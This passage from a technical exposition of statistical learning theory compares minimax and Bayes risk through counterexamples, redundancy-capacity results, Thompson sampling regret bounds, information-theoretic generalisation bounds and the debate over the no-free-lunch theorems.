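In the second row, a least favourable prior may not exist, but there is a sequence of priors, each on finitely many points, whose Bayes risks approach the minimax risk. The third row uses the finitely additive priors discussed earlier. The order of averaging can matter for these priors, and here the average over the data always comes first.

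The last row uses nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitesimals to the real numbers. These are positive numbers smaller than 1/k for every ordinary positive integer k. A prior can then give some sets of parameter values infinitesimal probability, or put its mass on an infinitesimal value of θ. Duanmu and colleagues prove equality for every statistical decision problem in this setting, and obtain the other rows by converting these priors into standard ones.

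### Ferguson's counterexample

A counterexample from Thomas Ferguson's 1967 textbook shows why some condition is necessary. The parameter θ is one of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and the learner must guess it from the same list without any data. The loss is 1 if the guess is too large, 0 if it is correct and −1 if it is too small. The learner should therefore guess as small a number as possible, but the list has no smallest number.

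For any randomised guess and any ε > 0, there is a K such that the guess is at least 1/K with probability at least 1 − ε. If θ = 1/(K + 1), the guess is too large with probability at least 1 − ε, so the expected loss is at least 1 − 2ε. Since ε is arbitrary, every rule has a worst-case risk of 1, and so the minimax risk is 1.

If the prior is fixed instead, then for any ε > 0 there is a K such that θ is at least 1/K with probability at least 1 − ε. The guess 1/(K + 1) is too small with at least that probability, so its average loss is at most −1 + 2ε. The Bayes risk is therefore −1 under every prior.

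Adding 1 to the loss and halving the result puts it between 0 and 1. On that scale, the Bayes risk is 0 under every prior, but every rule has a worst-case risk of 1. Bounding the risk under each prior separately therefore gives no useful worst-case bound here, even with randomised rules. Every prior is least favourable because they all have the same Bayes risk.

Θ is not compact because its limit point, 0, is missing. If we add 0 to Θ but do not allow it as a guess, every guess is too large when θ = 0. A prior with all its mass on 0 then has Bayes risk 1, and the equality holds. A finitely additive prior that gives every finite set probability zero has the same effect without adding a point, because θ is then below any fixed guess with probability 1.

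Θ is totally bounded, but the loss is not Lipschitz, because it can jump between arbitrarily close values of θ. Duanmu and colleagues also give a version with integers, in which the loss is Lipschitz but Θ is not totally bounded. The two sides are again 1 and −1.

### Equality without a least favourable prior

The equality can also hold when no prior attains the supremum. In an example from Tanaka, Θ is the interval [0, 1], and the risk is 1 − θ for θ > 0 but 0 at θ = 0, whatever the learner does. The minimax risk is 1, because the risk approaches 1 as θ decreases to 0. A prior concentrated on small positive values of θ has a Bayes risk just below 1, so the supremum over priors is also 1. But no prior has a Bayes risk of exactly 1, because the risk is below 1 everywhere. The risk is not upper semicontinuous, because it drops to 0 at θ = 0.

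The earlier Gaussian problem, where predicting the observation X has an expected excess of 1 at every θ, is a more common case. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes risk is τ²/(1 + τ²), which is 0.5 for τ² = 1, 0.94 for τ² = 16 and 0.99 for τ² = 100. Each Bayes risk is a lower bound on the minimax excess, and these bounds approach 1 as τ² grows, so the minimax excess is 1 and predicting X is minimax. No prior with total mass 1 has a Bayes risk of 1, because X is not the posterior mean under any such prior.

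### Redundancy and capacity

Under logarithmic loss, the minimax theorem gives a result that information theorists use to measure how rich a model is. Let P_θ now be the distribution of the whole training set S, and let q be the distribution that a learner uses to predict S. The expected total excess loss at θ is KL(P_θ‖q), called the redundancy. In data compression, it is the expected number of extra bits from using a code designed for q when the data come from P_θ.

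For a prior π, let p̄ be the average of the distributions P_θ, and let I_π(θ; S) be the mutual information between θ and S. Then

∫ KL(P_θ‖q) π(dθ) = I_π(θ; S) + KL(p̄‖q).

The last term is never negative, and is zero when q = p̄. The Bayes risk under π is therefore exactly I_π(θ; S), and the minimax equality becomes

min_q max_θ KL(P_θ‖q) = max_π I_π(θ; S).

The right-hand side is the capacity of a communication channel with input θ and output S. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) credits this result to Gallager, and adds that Merhav and Feder showed that the minimax code is close to the best possible for most other sources too. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) uses this quantity to measure a model's capacity, since richer models tend to have larger minimax redundancy. *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) extends the theorem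 to a family of measures with adjustable risk aversion.

For example, suppose S is a single label, which is always 0 if θ = 0 and is a fair coin toss if θ = 1. The learner predicts with p̄, so it gives the label 1 half the prior probability of θ = 1. The excess losses, in bits, are:

| Prior probability of θ = 1 | Excess at θ = 0 | Excess at θ = 1 | Average = mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
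| 0.2 | 0.152 | 0.737 | 0.269 |
| 0.4 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |

The prior probability 0.4 gives equal excess losses at both parameter values, so by the check described above, the prediction is minimax and the prior is least favourable. The prediction from the uniform prior has a slightly smaller average excess loss but a larger worst-case excess loss.

### Minimax prediction with a discrete prior

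Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, studies the prediction of sequences of symbols from a finite alphabet. The source can be any distribution in an arbitrary set C, and the symbols can depend on each other in any way. For every predictor, Ryabko constructs a Bayesian predictor whose prior is discrete, meaning that it puts all its mass on countably many members of C. For every source in C and every n, the Bayesian predictor's expected total excess loss over the first n symbols is at most about 8 log₂ n bits higher than the original predictor's.

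This difference, divided by n, tends to zero. Ryabko deduces that some discrete prior attains the minimax average loss in the long run, even if that loss is positive. For example, for each binary sequence in which the share of ones tends to 1/3, let C contain a source that produces that sequence with certainty. Predicting a 1 with probability 1/3 every time loses about 0.918 bits per symbol, which is the minimax value. Some mixture of countably many of these sources does equally well.

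This result is only part of a minimax theorem. It shows that a Bayesian predictor can be minimax, but Ryabko leaves open whether the largest Bayes risk equals the minimax loss in this long-run setting.

A predictor that is minimax at every n can also do much worse than another in the long run. Suppose C consists of all the deterministic binary sequences that are zero from some point onwards. Predicting with a fair coin is minimax at every n, with a loss of n bits. But C is countable, so a Bayesian mixture can give every sequence positive weight, and its total loss on each sequence then stays bounded as n grows.

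The result can fail when the source is outside C and the aim is to predict almost as well as the best member of C. In Ryabko's counterexample, each member of C is defined by a binary sequence x. It predicts a 1 with a fixed probability p as long as the data agree with x, and predicts the symbol 2 forever after the first disagreement. The true source produces one of these sequences with certainty, and the share of ones in each sequence tends to p.

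When p = 0.11, the binary entropy is about 0.5 bits. The member of C that follows the true sequence loses about 0.5 bits per symbol, as does a predictor that always assigns probability 0.11 to the symbol 1. A Bayesian mixture over C loses about 1 bit per symbol on average over these sequences. The matching member gives the first n symbols a probability of about 2^(−n/2), and the prior must also divide its weight among about 2^(n/2) typical beginnings, so the mixture gives the data a probability of about 2^(−n). Ryabko therefore recommends making the model large enough to include the true source, even if this makes the best achievable average loss positive.

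### Designing rules for the worst case

A minimax theorem lets researchers prove worst-case bounds using Bayesian arguments. They first find a bound for each prior, then replace any quantity that depends on the prior with its largest possible value. If the theorem's conditions hold, the result also bounds the minimax risk.

Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, derive a minimax bound from one that holds under every prior, for bandits with k arms, finitely many parameter values and bounded rewards. They start from a bound for Thompson sampling, which draws a parameter value from the posterior and picks the arm that would be best if that value were true. Over T rounds, its average regret is at most √(½ · k · H · T), where H is the entropy of the best arm's identity under the prior, in natural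 units. There are k arms, so H is at most ln k under any prior, and the minimax regret is at most √(½ · k · T · ln k). For 10 arms and 1,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 107.

Lattimore and Szepesvári had used the same approach for problems with limited feedback. Their *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) gives a regret bound of √(2kn) for n rounds of a k-armed bandit in which an adversary chooses the rewards, improving on earlier results by a factor of 2. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Minimax Excess Risk* (Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and Kasaei, 2022) applies the approach to supervised learning, turning bounds on Bayesian excess risk into minimax bounds for regularised least squares and for classes of finite VC dimension.

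These proofs show that a rule with a good worst-case bound exists, but do not construct it. Thompson sampling meets the regret bound under a given prior only when it uses that prior, so the first step produces a different rule for each prior. The minimax theorem then guarantees that a single rule exists, but does not show that it is Thompson sampling with any particular prior.

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, construct such rules directly. In each round, their algorithm chooses a new "algorithmic belief", a joint distribution over models of the environment and best decisions. It picks this belief by approximately maximising a quantity that bounds the worst-case regret, then uses the resulting posterior to choose an action. The regret bound holds whether or not the belief is true, even if an adversary chooses the rewards. In their experiments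 on bandits with yes-or-no rewards, the algorithm performed about as well as Thompson sampling when the reward probabilities were fixed, and better when they changed over time.

Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, put the prior on the adversary's future rewards. Their learner sees the past rewards of all N actions, simulates the remaining rounds from the prior and picks the action with the highest total reward. The regret is exactly the sum of the regret the learner would expect if the prior were correct and an excess that arises because the real adversary behaves differently.

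Terenin and Negrea look for a prior that gives a strong lower bound on the minimax regret. If every action has the same expected reward in each round given the past, all learners have the same expected regret, so this regret is a lower bound on the minimax regret. Independent rewards of −1 or 1 with equal probability have this property and give a bound of order √(T log N). For a Gaussian version of this prior, Terenin and Negrea show that the excess is at most of the same order against any adversary with rewards between −1 and 1, so Thompson sampling attains the minimax rate. They extend the method to actions in the interval [0, 1], where the rewards are at most β in absolute value and change by at most λ per unit of distance. The regret there is at most of order β√(T log(1 + λ)).

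## Do the two views give different learning rates?

The Bayes risk is never above the minimax risk, but it doesn't always fall faster as the number of examples n grows. In the threshold problem both fall at the rate 1/n, since the Bayes risk under a uniform prior is 1/(2(n + 2)) and the minimax risk is at most 1/(2(n + 1)). In other problems the Bayes risk falls much faster than the minimax risk. Information theory helps to tell these cases apart, because it gives bounds on prior-averaged error that can be compared with bounds based on the VC dimension.

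### How much each worst case costs

Haussler and colleagues attribute the pessimism of VC bounds to three worst cases: the hardest target, the hardest input distribution and the worst rule that fits the data. Within a single problem, these can loosen the bound by very different amounts.

For thresholds with uniform inputs and n = 100 examples, the minimax risk is at most 1 per cent above the Bayes risk under a uniform prior. The input distribution can matter much more. If the inputs take only ten equally common values, the error falls exponentially with n, but a bound that depends only on n and the VC dimension must also cover continuous inputs, for which the error falls more slowly. The worst predictor that fits the data puts its threshold at whichever end of the interval the data leave open is farther from the true threshold. Its average error under the uniform prior is 3/(2(n + 2)), three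 times that of the midpoint rule.

In general, allowing for the worst rule can add a logarithmic factor to the error bound. For a class of VC dimension d, any rule that fits the training data has error at most about (d/n) ln(n/d), while the best rule achieves d/n. Haussler and colleagues cite a result that the leading constant in the logarithmic bound can't be reduced below 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

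They study two rules instead of bounding the worst rule that fits the data. One is the best rule under the prior, and the other is the Gibbs rule, which draws a function at random from the posterior and predicts with it.

### From a prior average to a bound without a prior

Suppose the labels have no noise and the learner sees them one at a time. Before each label, let p be the posterior probability that it is 1. The best prediction is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The Gibbs rule is wrong when its function and the true one disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The label carries H(p) bits of information on average, where H is the binary entropy. For every p,

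min(p, 1 − p) ≤ 2p(1 − p) ≤ ½ · H(p).

At p = 0.9, for example, the three quantities are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.23. The probability of a mistake is therefore at most half the expected information from the label.

A label with posterior probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information. The product of these probabilities is the prior probability of the whole sequence of labels, so the total information is minus the base-2 logarithm of that prior probability. Its expected value is the entropy of the label sequence. Haussler and colleagues prove that when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the expected information never increases from one label to the next. The expected information from label n + 1 is therefore at most the average over the first n + 1 labels.

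Finally, an entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ways, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from m. This grows like m^d instead of 2^m. With m = n + 1, the three steps give

R(π) ≤ (1/(2m)) · log₂[C(m, 0) + … + C(m, d)] ≈ (d/(2n)) · log₂(n/d).

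The prior no longer appears on the right-hand side of the bound, but the rule that meets the bound still depends on the prior. The bound therefore does not guarantee that a single rule works for every prior.

The threshold problem shows how much each step loses. Under a uniform prior, the next input falls between a and b with average probability 2/(n + 2), and its label then carries ½ nat on average (a nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits). Label n + 1 therefore carries 1/(n + 2) nats. There are m + 1 ways to label m inputs. With 100 examples:

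| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average error of the best rule | 0.0049 |
| Average error of the Gibbs rule | 0.0065 |
| Half the information from label 101, in bits | 0.0071 |
| Half the average information over 101 labels | 0.030 |
| The same, with the entropy replaced by log₂ 102 | 0.033 |

Most of the loss comes from replacing the last label's information with the average. The first label carries 0.72 bits and the 101st only 0.014, so the average is much larger than the last value. This replacement also introduces the logarithm in the bound.

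Haussler and colleagues remove the logarithm by deriving a Bayesian bound from a worst-case one. An earlier algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has error at most d/(n + 1) for every target and every input distribution. That bound therefore holds under every prior, and the best rule for a given prior must do at least as well. For thresholds with 100 examples, the bound is 0.0099.

For half-spaces, rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and unions of intervals, some priors and input distributions give a Bayes risk of about d/(2n), so a bound that holds for all priors can be improved by at most a factor of two. These priors are artificial, but Haussler and colleagues also report a more natural case, in which the class is half-spaces in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, and the directions of the inputs and the target are uniformly distributed. When d is large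 and n is much larger than d, calculations from statistical physics give an average error of about 0.44d/n for the best rule and 0.62d/n for the Gibbs rule. Averaging over this prior therefore changes the constant but not the d/n rate.

### Minimum excess risk

Xu and Raginsky extend this approach to noisy labels and other losses. Their minimum excess risk is the Bayes risk minus the average error of someone who knows θ. Under logarithmic loss, it equals

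I_n = I(θ; y | x, S),

the information that the label y of a fresh input x would give about θ to someone who already has the training set S.

For a smooth model with d parameters and a suitable prior density on a bounded region, the whole training set carries

I(θ; S) = (d/2) ln n + C_π + o(1)

nats of information about θ. The prior affects only C_π, which does not depend on n. One more example adds about d/(2n) nats, so I_n is at most of that order. Xu and Raginsky then bound the minimum excess risk for other losses in terms of I_n:

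| Loss | Minimum excess risk | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | I_n | d/n |
| Squared, with outcomes between −b and b | at most 2b² · I_n | b²d/n |
| Zero-one, noisy labels | at most √(I_n/2) | √(d/n) |
| Zero-one, realisable | at most I_n/(2 ln 2) | d/n |

In the last row, d is the VC dimension instead of the number of parameters. The third row has a square root because two distributions with a small divergence can differ by a larger amount in the probability they give to an event. For example, a divergence of 0.005 nats allows a difference of up to 0.05. All the orders are upper bounds, and a particular prior can give a faster rate.

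The minimum excess risk contains no approximation error, the error that comes from a badly chosen class. The learner may use any prediction rule, and the truth comes from the family that the prior describes, so the excess risk comes only from not knowing θ. If the prior covers both straight lines and quadratics, the excess risk from not knowing which kind is true vanishes once the data identify it. If the prior covers only straight lines and the truth is a quadratic, the penalty for the wrong prior can include an error that remains however many examples there are.

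### A lower bound from rate-distortion theory

Nokleby and Beirami bound the average error from below by calculating how much information about θ a learner needs to predict well. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest amount of information about θ that allows an average excess error of at most D. A rule's output depends on θ only through the training set, so it can't carry more information about θ than I(θ; S). A rule can therefore have an average excess error of at most D only if R(D) ≤ I(θ; S).

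For thresholds, suppose a rule outputs ŵ with average error D. The differential entropy of a random variable with mean absolute value D is at most ln(2eD). Once ŵ is known, the entropy of w is therefore at most ln(2eD), whereas it was 0 under the uniform prior. So ŵ carries at least ln(1/(2eD)) nats about w. By Sauer's lemma, the training labels carry at most ln(en) nats. Therefore

ln(1/(2eD)) ≤ ln(en), which gives D ≥ 1/(2e²n).

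With 100 examples, the lower bound is about 0.0007. The general formula for k real parameters, VC dimension d and n ≥ d is

average excess error ≥ (μ/(2e)) · e^(h/k) · (d/(en))^(d/k),

where h is the differential entropy of the prior. Setting k = d = μ = 1 and h = 0 gives the threshold bound again. Nokleby and Beirami print n/2 for this example, which must be a misprint because an error can't exceed 1.

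The constant μ measures how sensitive the classifier is to its parameters. The probability that two classifiers disagree must, on average, be at least μ times the largest coordinate difference between their parameters. This condition fails in models where very different parameters give the same classifier, as in many neural networks, unless the parameters can be redefined to remove the duplication. The formula also requires noise-free labels, an input distribution that doesn't depend on θ, and a rule that outputs a single parameter value. For thresholds under a uniform prior, the midpoint rule meets the last requirement, and no rule, even one that doesn't meet it, has a lower average error.

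Independent noise in the training labels has little effect on the rate. Nokleby and Beirami show that the information about w lost to this noise equals the remaining uncertainty about which labels are wrong. For thresholds, this uncertainty stays bounded as n grows, because only labels near the threshold remain in doubt. The loss raises the lower bound on the error by at most a constant factor.

When k = d, the lower bound is of order d/n, provided that μ and e^(h/k) don't shrink as d grows. For half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, however, the VC dimension is d but only d − 1 numbers are needed to specify a direction. The bound is then of order (d/n)^(d/(d−1)), or 1/n² when d = 2. This lower bound is valid, but it allows faster learning than anyone can achieve.

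The mistake is in the estimate of the information. As a line through the origin turns full circle, the labelling changes twice for each input, so n inputs have at most 2n labellings. Sauer's lemma gives a looser limit of n(n + 1)/2 + 1. For 100 inputs, the two limits are 200 and 5,051. The labels therefore carry at most ln(2n) nats, which grows half as fast as the VC estimate. Using this smaller estimate restores a lower bound of order 1/n. Nokleby and Beirami also get 1/n for d = 2 by direct calculation, but for sectors that start at a fixed direction instead of half-planes. For uniform half-planes, the argument used in the threshold problem gives a Bayes risk of exactly 1/(2(n + 1)).

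A larger VC dimension raises VC upper bounds on error but lowers this lower bound, because it allows the labels to carry more information.

### The bounds at 100 examples

A further upper bound for thresholds comes from Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*. They imagine n pairs of examples, with a fair coin toss for each pair deciding which member goes into the training set. Their measure, the conditional mutual information or CMI, is the amount that the learned predictor reveals about the tosses to someone who knows all the pairs. It is at most ln 2 nats per pair. For a rule without training errors, the expected error is at most 3 · CMI/n at every data distribution. Nokleby and Beirami derive (3 ln n + 6)/n from this for thresholds. Their own upper bound on the minimum excess risk is (3d/n) · ln(en/d). With 100 examples and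 a uniform prior on the threshold:

| Bound or exact value | Average error |
|---|---|
| Rate-distortion lower bound, 1/(2e²n) | 0.0007 |
| The same, with the exact value of I(w; S) | 0.0028 |
| Exact Bayes risk | 0.0049 |
| Upper bound d/(n + 1) | 0.0099 |
| Upper bound from Haussler and colleagues, using Sauer's lemma | 0.033 |
| Upper bound from Nokleby and Beirami | 0.17 |
| Upper bound from Steinke and Zakynthinou | 0.20 |

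The exact value of I(w; S) is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1) nats. For n = 100 this is 4.2 nats, compared with 5.6 from the VC estimate. The difference between these two values accounts for most of the distance between the lower bound and the Bayes risk.

The last two upper bounds are 34 and 40 times the Bayes risk. Part of this gap comes from the constant 3, which applies to many kinds of loss. For zero-one loss, it could be reduced to 1/(2 ln 2), about 0.72. Most of the rest comes from the logarithm. The bounds therefore show that the average rate is 1/n up to a logarithm, but they are too loose to predict the error at n = 100.

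### Information between the training data and the output

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use mutual information differently. The quantity I(θ; S) measures what the data reveal about the truth, so a large value makes good prediction possible. Their bound instead uses the information between the training set S and the learned predictor h. A large value means that the predictor depends heavily on its particular sample and may have overfitted. For a fixed θ and losses between 0 and 1,

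|E_θ[L(h, θ) − L̂(h, S)]| ≤ √(I_θ(S; h)/(2n)).

The proof can reuse the change of measure from Catoni's bound. Compare the real pair (S, h) with an artificial pair in which h has the same distribution but is independent of S. The divergence between the two joint distributions is I_θ(S; h). For the artificial pair, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean of e^(β · gap) by e^(β²/(8n)). The change of measure then gives

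E_θ[gap] ≤ I_θ(S; h)/β + β/(8n),

and β = √(8n · I_θ(S; h)) minimises the right-hand side. The same argument with the sign of the gap reversed gives the other half of the bound.

If a rule chooses among M predictors, I_θ(S; h) is at most ln M nats, so the expected gap is at most √(ln M/(2n)). But the midpoint rule outputs a real number computed from continuous data, which makes I_θ(S; h) infinite even though the gap is at most 1/(2(n + 1)). Rounding the threshold to the nearest hundredth reduces the information to at most ln 101 nats and gives a bound of 0.15 for 100 examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced their paired examples to avoid infinite values, since revealing one training point then adds at most one bit.

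Researchers are still improving bounds of this type. In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) bound the probability of a large gap using several other measures of the dependence between S and h. They too assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so if θ has a prior, the bounds apply at each fixed θ.

### Conditioning on θ under a prior

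With a prior on θ, averaging the 2017 bound over θ and applying Jensen's inequality to the square root gives

|E_π[gap]| ≤ √(I(S; h | θ)/(2n)).

The information is conditional on θ because the bound came from comparing training sets with the same θ. (CMI conditions on the pairs of examples instead.) Without this condition, the mutual information also includes what the predictor reveals about θ. To see this, note that h depends on θ only through S, so adding θ to S tells us nothing more about h:

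I(S, θ; h) = I(S; h).

By the chain rule for mutual information, the left-hand side is also I(θ; h) + I(S; h | θ). Therefore

I(S; h | θ) = I(S; h) − I(θ; h).

The subtracted term is the information the predictor contains about the truth, which reflects successful learning rather than overfitting. Using I(S; h) instead would give a valid but looser bound.

Under the earlier two-point prior, w is either 0.25 or 0.75. With nine examples, a rule that outputs 0.25 when the data don't settle which value is correct almost always outputs w. The output carries 0.693 nats of information about the training set, but 0.686 of these are about w, leaving 0.007. The unconditional bound on the average gap is 0.20 and the conditional bound is 0.02. The actual average gap is 0.0005.

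The difference can also affect the rate. Under a uniform prior on w, the Gibbs rule picks a threshold uniformly between a and b. Given S, its output has the same distribution as w, so I(S; h) equals I(w; S), which grows like ln n, but the conditional information approaches a constant, about 0.86 nats by numerical integration. With 100 examples, the unconditional bound is 0.145, the conditional bound is about 0.065, and the actual average gap is 0.0065. Conditioning removes the logarithm from the bound, but the bound still falls like 1/√n, while the gap falls like 1/n.

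The unconditional quantity, I(S; h), is useful for bounding excess risk. In *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, Xu and Raginsky bound the minimum excess risk by the same expression, √(I(S; h)/(2n)), when h is drawn from the posterior and the inputs don't depend on θ. In that case I(S; h) equals I(θ; S), the information the data reveal about θ, which belongs in the bound because it measures how much there was to learn.

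### When average and worst-case rates agree

Nokleby, Beirami and Calderbank (2016), in *Rate-Distortion Bounds on Bayes Risk in Supervised Learning*, note that the Bayes risk may be far below the minimax risk if the prior is strong. But in one of their examples, estimating the probabilities of a finite set of outcomes, their lower bounds on the average error almost match the minimax error for large n.

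The rates agree when a lower bound on the average has the same order as an upper bound that holds at every θ. This is typical when the prior has a density, nearby parameter values are hard to tell apart, and most values are about as hard as the worst. A narrower prior then helps only at small sample sizes. In the threshold problem, let the prior be uniform on a stretch of width s. Only inputs inside the stretch are informative, and if N of them fall there, the average error of the best rule is s/(2(N + 2)). Averaging over N gives:

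| Width of the prior | Bayes risk at n = 100 | Bayes risk at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0049 | 0.0000500 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.0000499 |
| 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.0000495 |
| 0.001 | 0.00024 | 0.0000450 |

The prior of width 0.001 reduces the error by a factor of 20 with 100 examples but by only 10 per cent with 10,000. Once n is well above 1/s, the data locate the threshold more precisely than the prior does, and the error falls like 1/n for every width. Under a prior on finitely many thresholds, such as the earlier two-point prior, the average error falls exponentially, but the minimax risk over the whole interval still falls like 1/n.

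Even a uniform prior can change the rate if the hardest parameter values are rare. Suppose there are no inputs, each label is 1 with probability θ, and the learner predicts the next label under zero-one loss. Predicting the less likely label adds |2θ − 1| to the error. With 100 examples, the excess risk of predicting the majority label in the sample is largest, about 0.017, when θ is near 0.46 or 0.54. This rule is also optimal under a prior that gives these two values probability 1/2 each, so it is minimax. Its worst-case excess risk falls roughly as 0.17/√n.

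Under a uniform prior on θ, the majority rule is again the best rule, but for even n its average excess risk is 1/(4(n + 1)), or about 0.0025 at n = 100. The rule is likely to err only when θ is within about 1/√n of 1/2. These values have prior probability of order 1/√n and excess risk of order 1/√n, so they contribute a term of order 1/n to the average. The general bound √(I_n/2) is about 0.05 at n = 100 and falls like 1/√n, so it gives the minimax rate rather than the faster 1/n rate of the average.

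The separation is greatest when no uniform rate exists. Haussler and colleagues consider a nested sequence of classes with finite VC dimensions d₁, d₂, … that increase without limit. The prior chooses class i with probability αᵢ and then a function from that class. The expected number of mistakes in predicting the first m labels is at most

½ · [H(α) + log₂(m + 1) · (α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …)],

where H(α) is the entropy in bits of the choice of class. If αᵢ = 2^(−i) and dᵢ = i, both H(α) and the sum are 2, so the learner expects at most 11 mistakes in the first 1,023 labels, whatever the prior within each class. The union of the classes has infinite VC dimension, so by the no-free-lunch argument every rule has a worst-case error of at least 1/4 at every sample size.

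## Which guarantee should one rely on?

The low average error for the nested classes comes entirely from the prior. Under a uniform prior over all functions, no rule learns anything about unseen inputs. The "no-free-lunch" theorems assume that uniform prior, and people draw very different lessons from them.

### Counting the functions that fit the data

Suppose there are N possible inputs and k possible labels, so there are k^N functions from inputs to labels. The learner sees the correct labels of n distinct inputs. A function that agrees with them can assign any label to each of the other N − n inputs, so k^(N−n) functions still fit. Fixing the label at one unseen input leaves N − n − 1 free choices, so k^(N−n−1) of the fitting functions give each label there. This proves the theorem that, at an unseen input, every label is equally common among the functions that fit the data.

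In the modulo-19 example of Ebtekar and colleagues, the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so f(0) = 0. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, because the extra term is zero at all three inputs, and it gives f(0) = 9. As counted earlier, the functions that fit the data include exactly as many with f(0) = 9 as with f(0) = 0.

To turn this count into a statement about error, one has to weight the functions. Equal weights amount to a uniform prior, under which any prediction at an unseen input is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. If test inputs are uniform over all N, the Bayes risk is therefore

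R(π) = (1 − n/N)(1 − 1/k),

which a rule attains by remembering its training labels and guessing anything elsewhere. With 19 inputs, 19 labels and three examples, this is 0.80.

The Bayes risk never exceeds the minimax risk, so every rule has an error of at least 0.80 for some function. With two labels and at most half the inputs seen, the formula gives the lower bound of 1/4 used earlier. One can accept these worst-case results without believing the uniform prior, because the prior is only a step in the proof. A function that is difficult for one rule can still be learned by another, since a rule that always outputs that function makes no errors on it.

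*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a smaller example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 deterministic prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one, because for a given rule each pattern of right and wrong predictions determines a single history. So under the uniform prior on histories, all the rules have the same distribution of errors, and not just the same average.

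### Why bounds on the gap survive

A uniform bound on the generalisation gap is consistent with all this, because it allows the training error to be large. Suppose an input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, all 2⁴⁰ combinations are equally common, and a coin toss decides the label of each combination. A rule takes a list of 1,000 unrelated classifiers and picks the one with the lowest training error on 10,000 examples. Every classifier has a population error within a few millionths of 1/2, but the chosen one has, by luck, a training error of about 0.484. The gap is about 0.016, which is within the uniform bound √(ln M/(2n)) = 0.019 for M = 1,000 classifiers and n = 10,000 examples.

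Sterkenburg and Grünwald use the same reasoning to reconcile learning guarantees with the no-free-lunch theorem. For every data distribution, the rule that minimises training error has an expected error within 0.019 of the best classifier on the list, and the rule that maximises training error has one within 0.019 of the worst. Both bounds therefore hold under every prior, including the uniform one. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the two rules do equally well on unseen inputs under the uniform prior. This is consistent with the bounds because the best and worst classifiers then both have error close to 1/2, so no classifier on the list does much better than chance.

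The no-free-lunch theorems concern error on inputs outside the training set, whereas population error also includes inputs the learner has seen. Some writers had explained the contradiction by this difference, but with 40 features and 10,000 examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the expected difference between the two errors at no more than 10,000/2⁴⁰, or about one part in a hundred million.

### Is every rule as good as any other?

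David Wolpert, who published the first of the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, concludes that no learning rule is better than another unless one assumes something about which target functions are likely. He illustrates this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) with cross-validation, which compares several learning rules on held-out data and uses the one with the lowest error. "Anti-cross-validation" uses the one with the highest error. The two have the same error on unseen inputs when averaged over all target functions.

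Wolpert says that he uses the uniform distribution to compare rules, not to describe the world, so pointing out that the real world is not uniform does not answer his argument. He also proves a similar theorem for search algorithms that averages over priors. A uniform average over all possible priors gives every function the same total weight by symmetry, so the comparison reduces to the earlier one. Whatever advantage one algorithm has under some priors, its rival has the same total advantage under the rest. Defending a rule therefore requires an argument for a particular kind of non-uniform prior. Wolpert also objects that frequentist bounds hold the unknown function fixed and average over data the learner has already seen, which is the complaint behind the conditionality argument.

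Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform prior needs a justification too. Under it, an unseen label is equally likely to take either value however many examples the learner has seen, so adopting it means assuming that learning is impossible. Averaging uniformly over priors makes the same assumption. They also ask what a probability over learning problems would mean. If it is a degree of belief, few philosophers or statisticians still accept that ignorance requires a uniform prior. If it is a physical chance, someone needs to explain what process produces it.

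They then point out that the theorems treat a rule as a function of the data alone, while many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model. The user states an assumption by choosing the model, and the method has a guarantee relative to that choice. For a simple form of cross-validation, train m rules on half of n examples and choose the one with the lowest error on the other half. Its expected error is at most

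(lowest expected error among the m rules) + √(ln m / n)

for every data distribution. With 100 rules and 10,000 examples, the last term is 0.021. Reversing the argument shows that anti-cross-validation comes within 0.021 of the worst rule.

These two bounds also imply that the expected error of anti-cross-validation can be at most 0.043 lower than that of cross-validation, and only if all 100 rules have error rates within 0.043 of each other. The expected error of cross-validation can be lower by almost 1, when some rules are nearly perfect and others are nearly always wrong. The two methods have the same average error over all functions because, for nearly all functions, the candidate rules are equally useless. Wolpert mentions head-to-head differences of this sort as a possible future justification for cross-validation. They already seem a good reason to prefer it to anti-cross-validation.

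One still has to justify the choice of candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying a model may require an earlier inference with its own assumptions, and that this leads back to the ordinary problem of induction. They also note that in deep learning it is hard to separate the model from the method.

### The case for averaging over a prior

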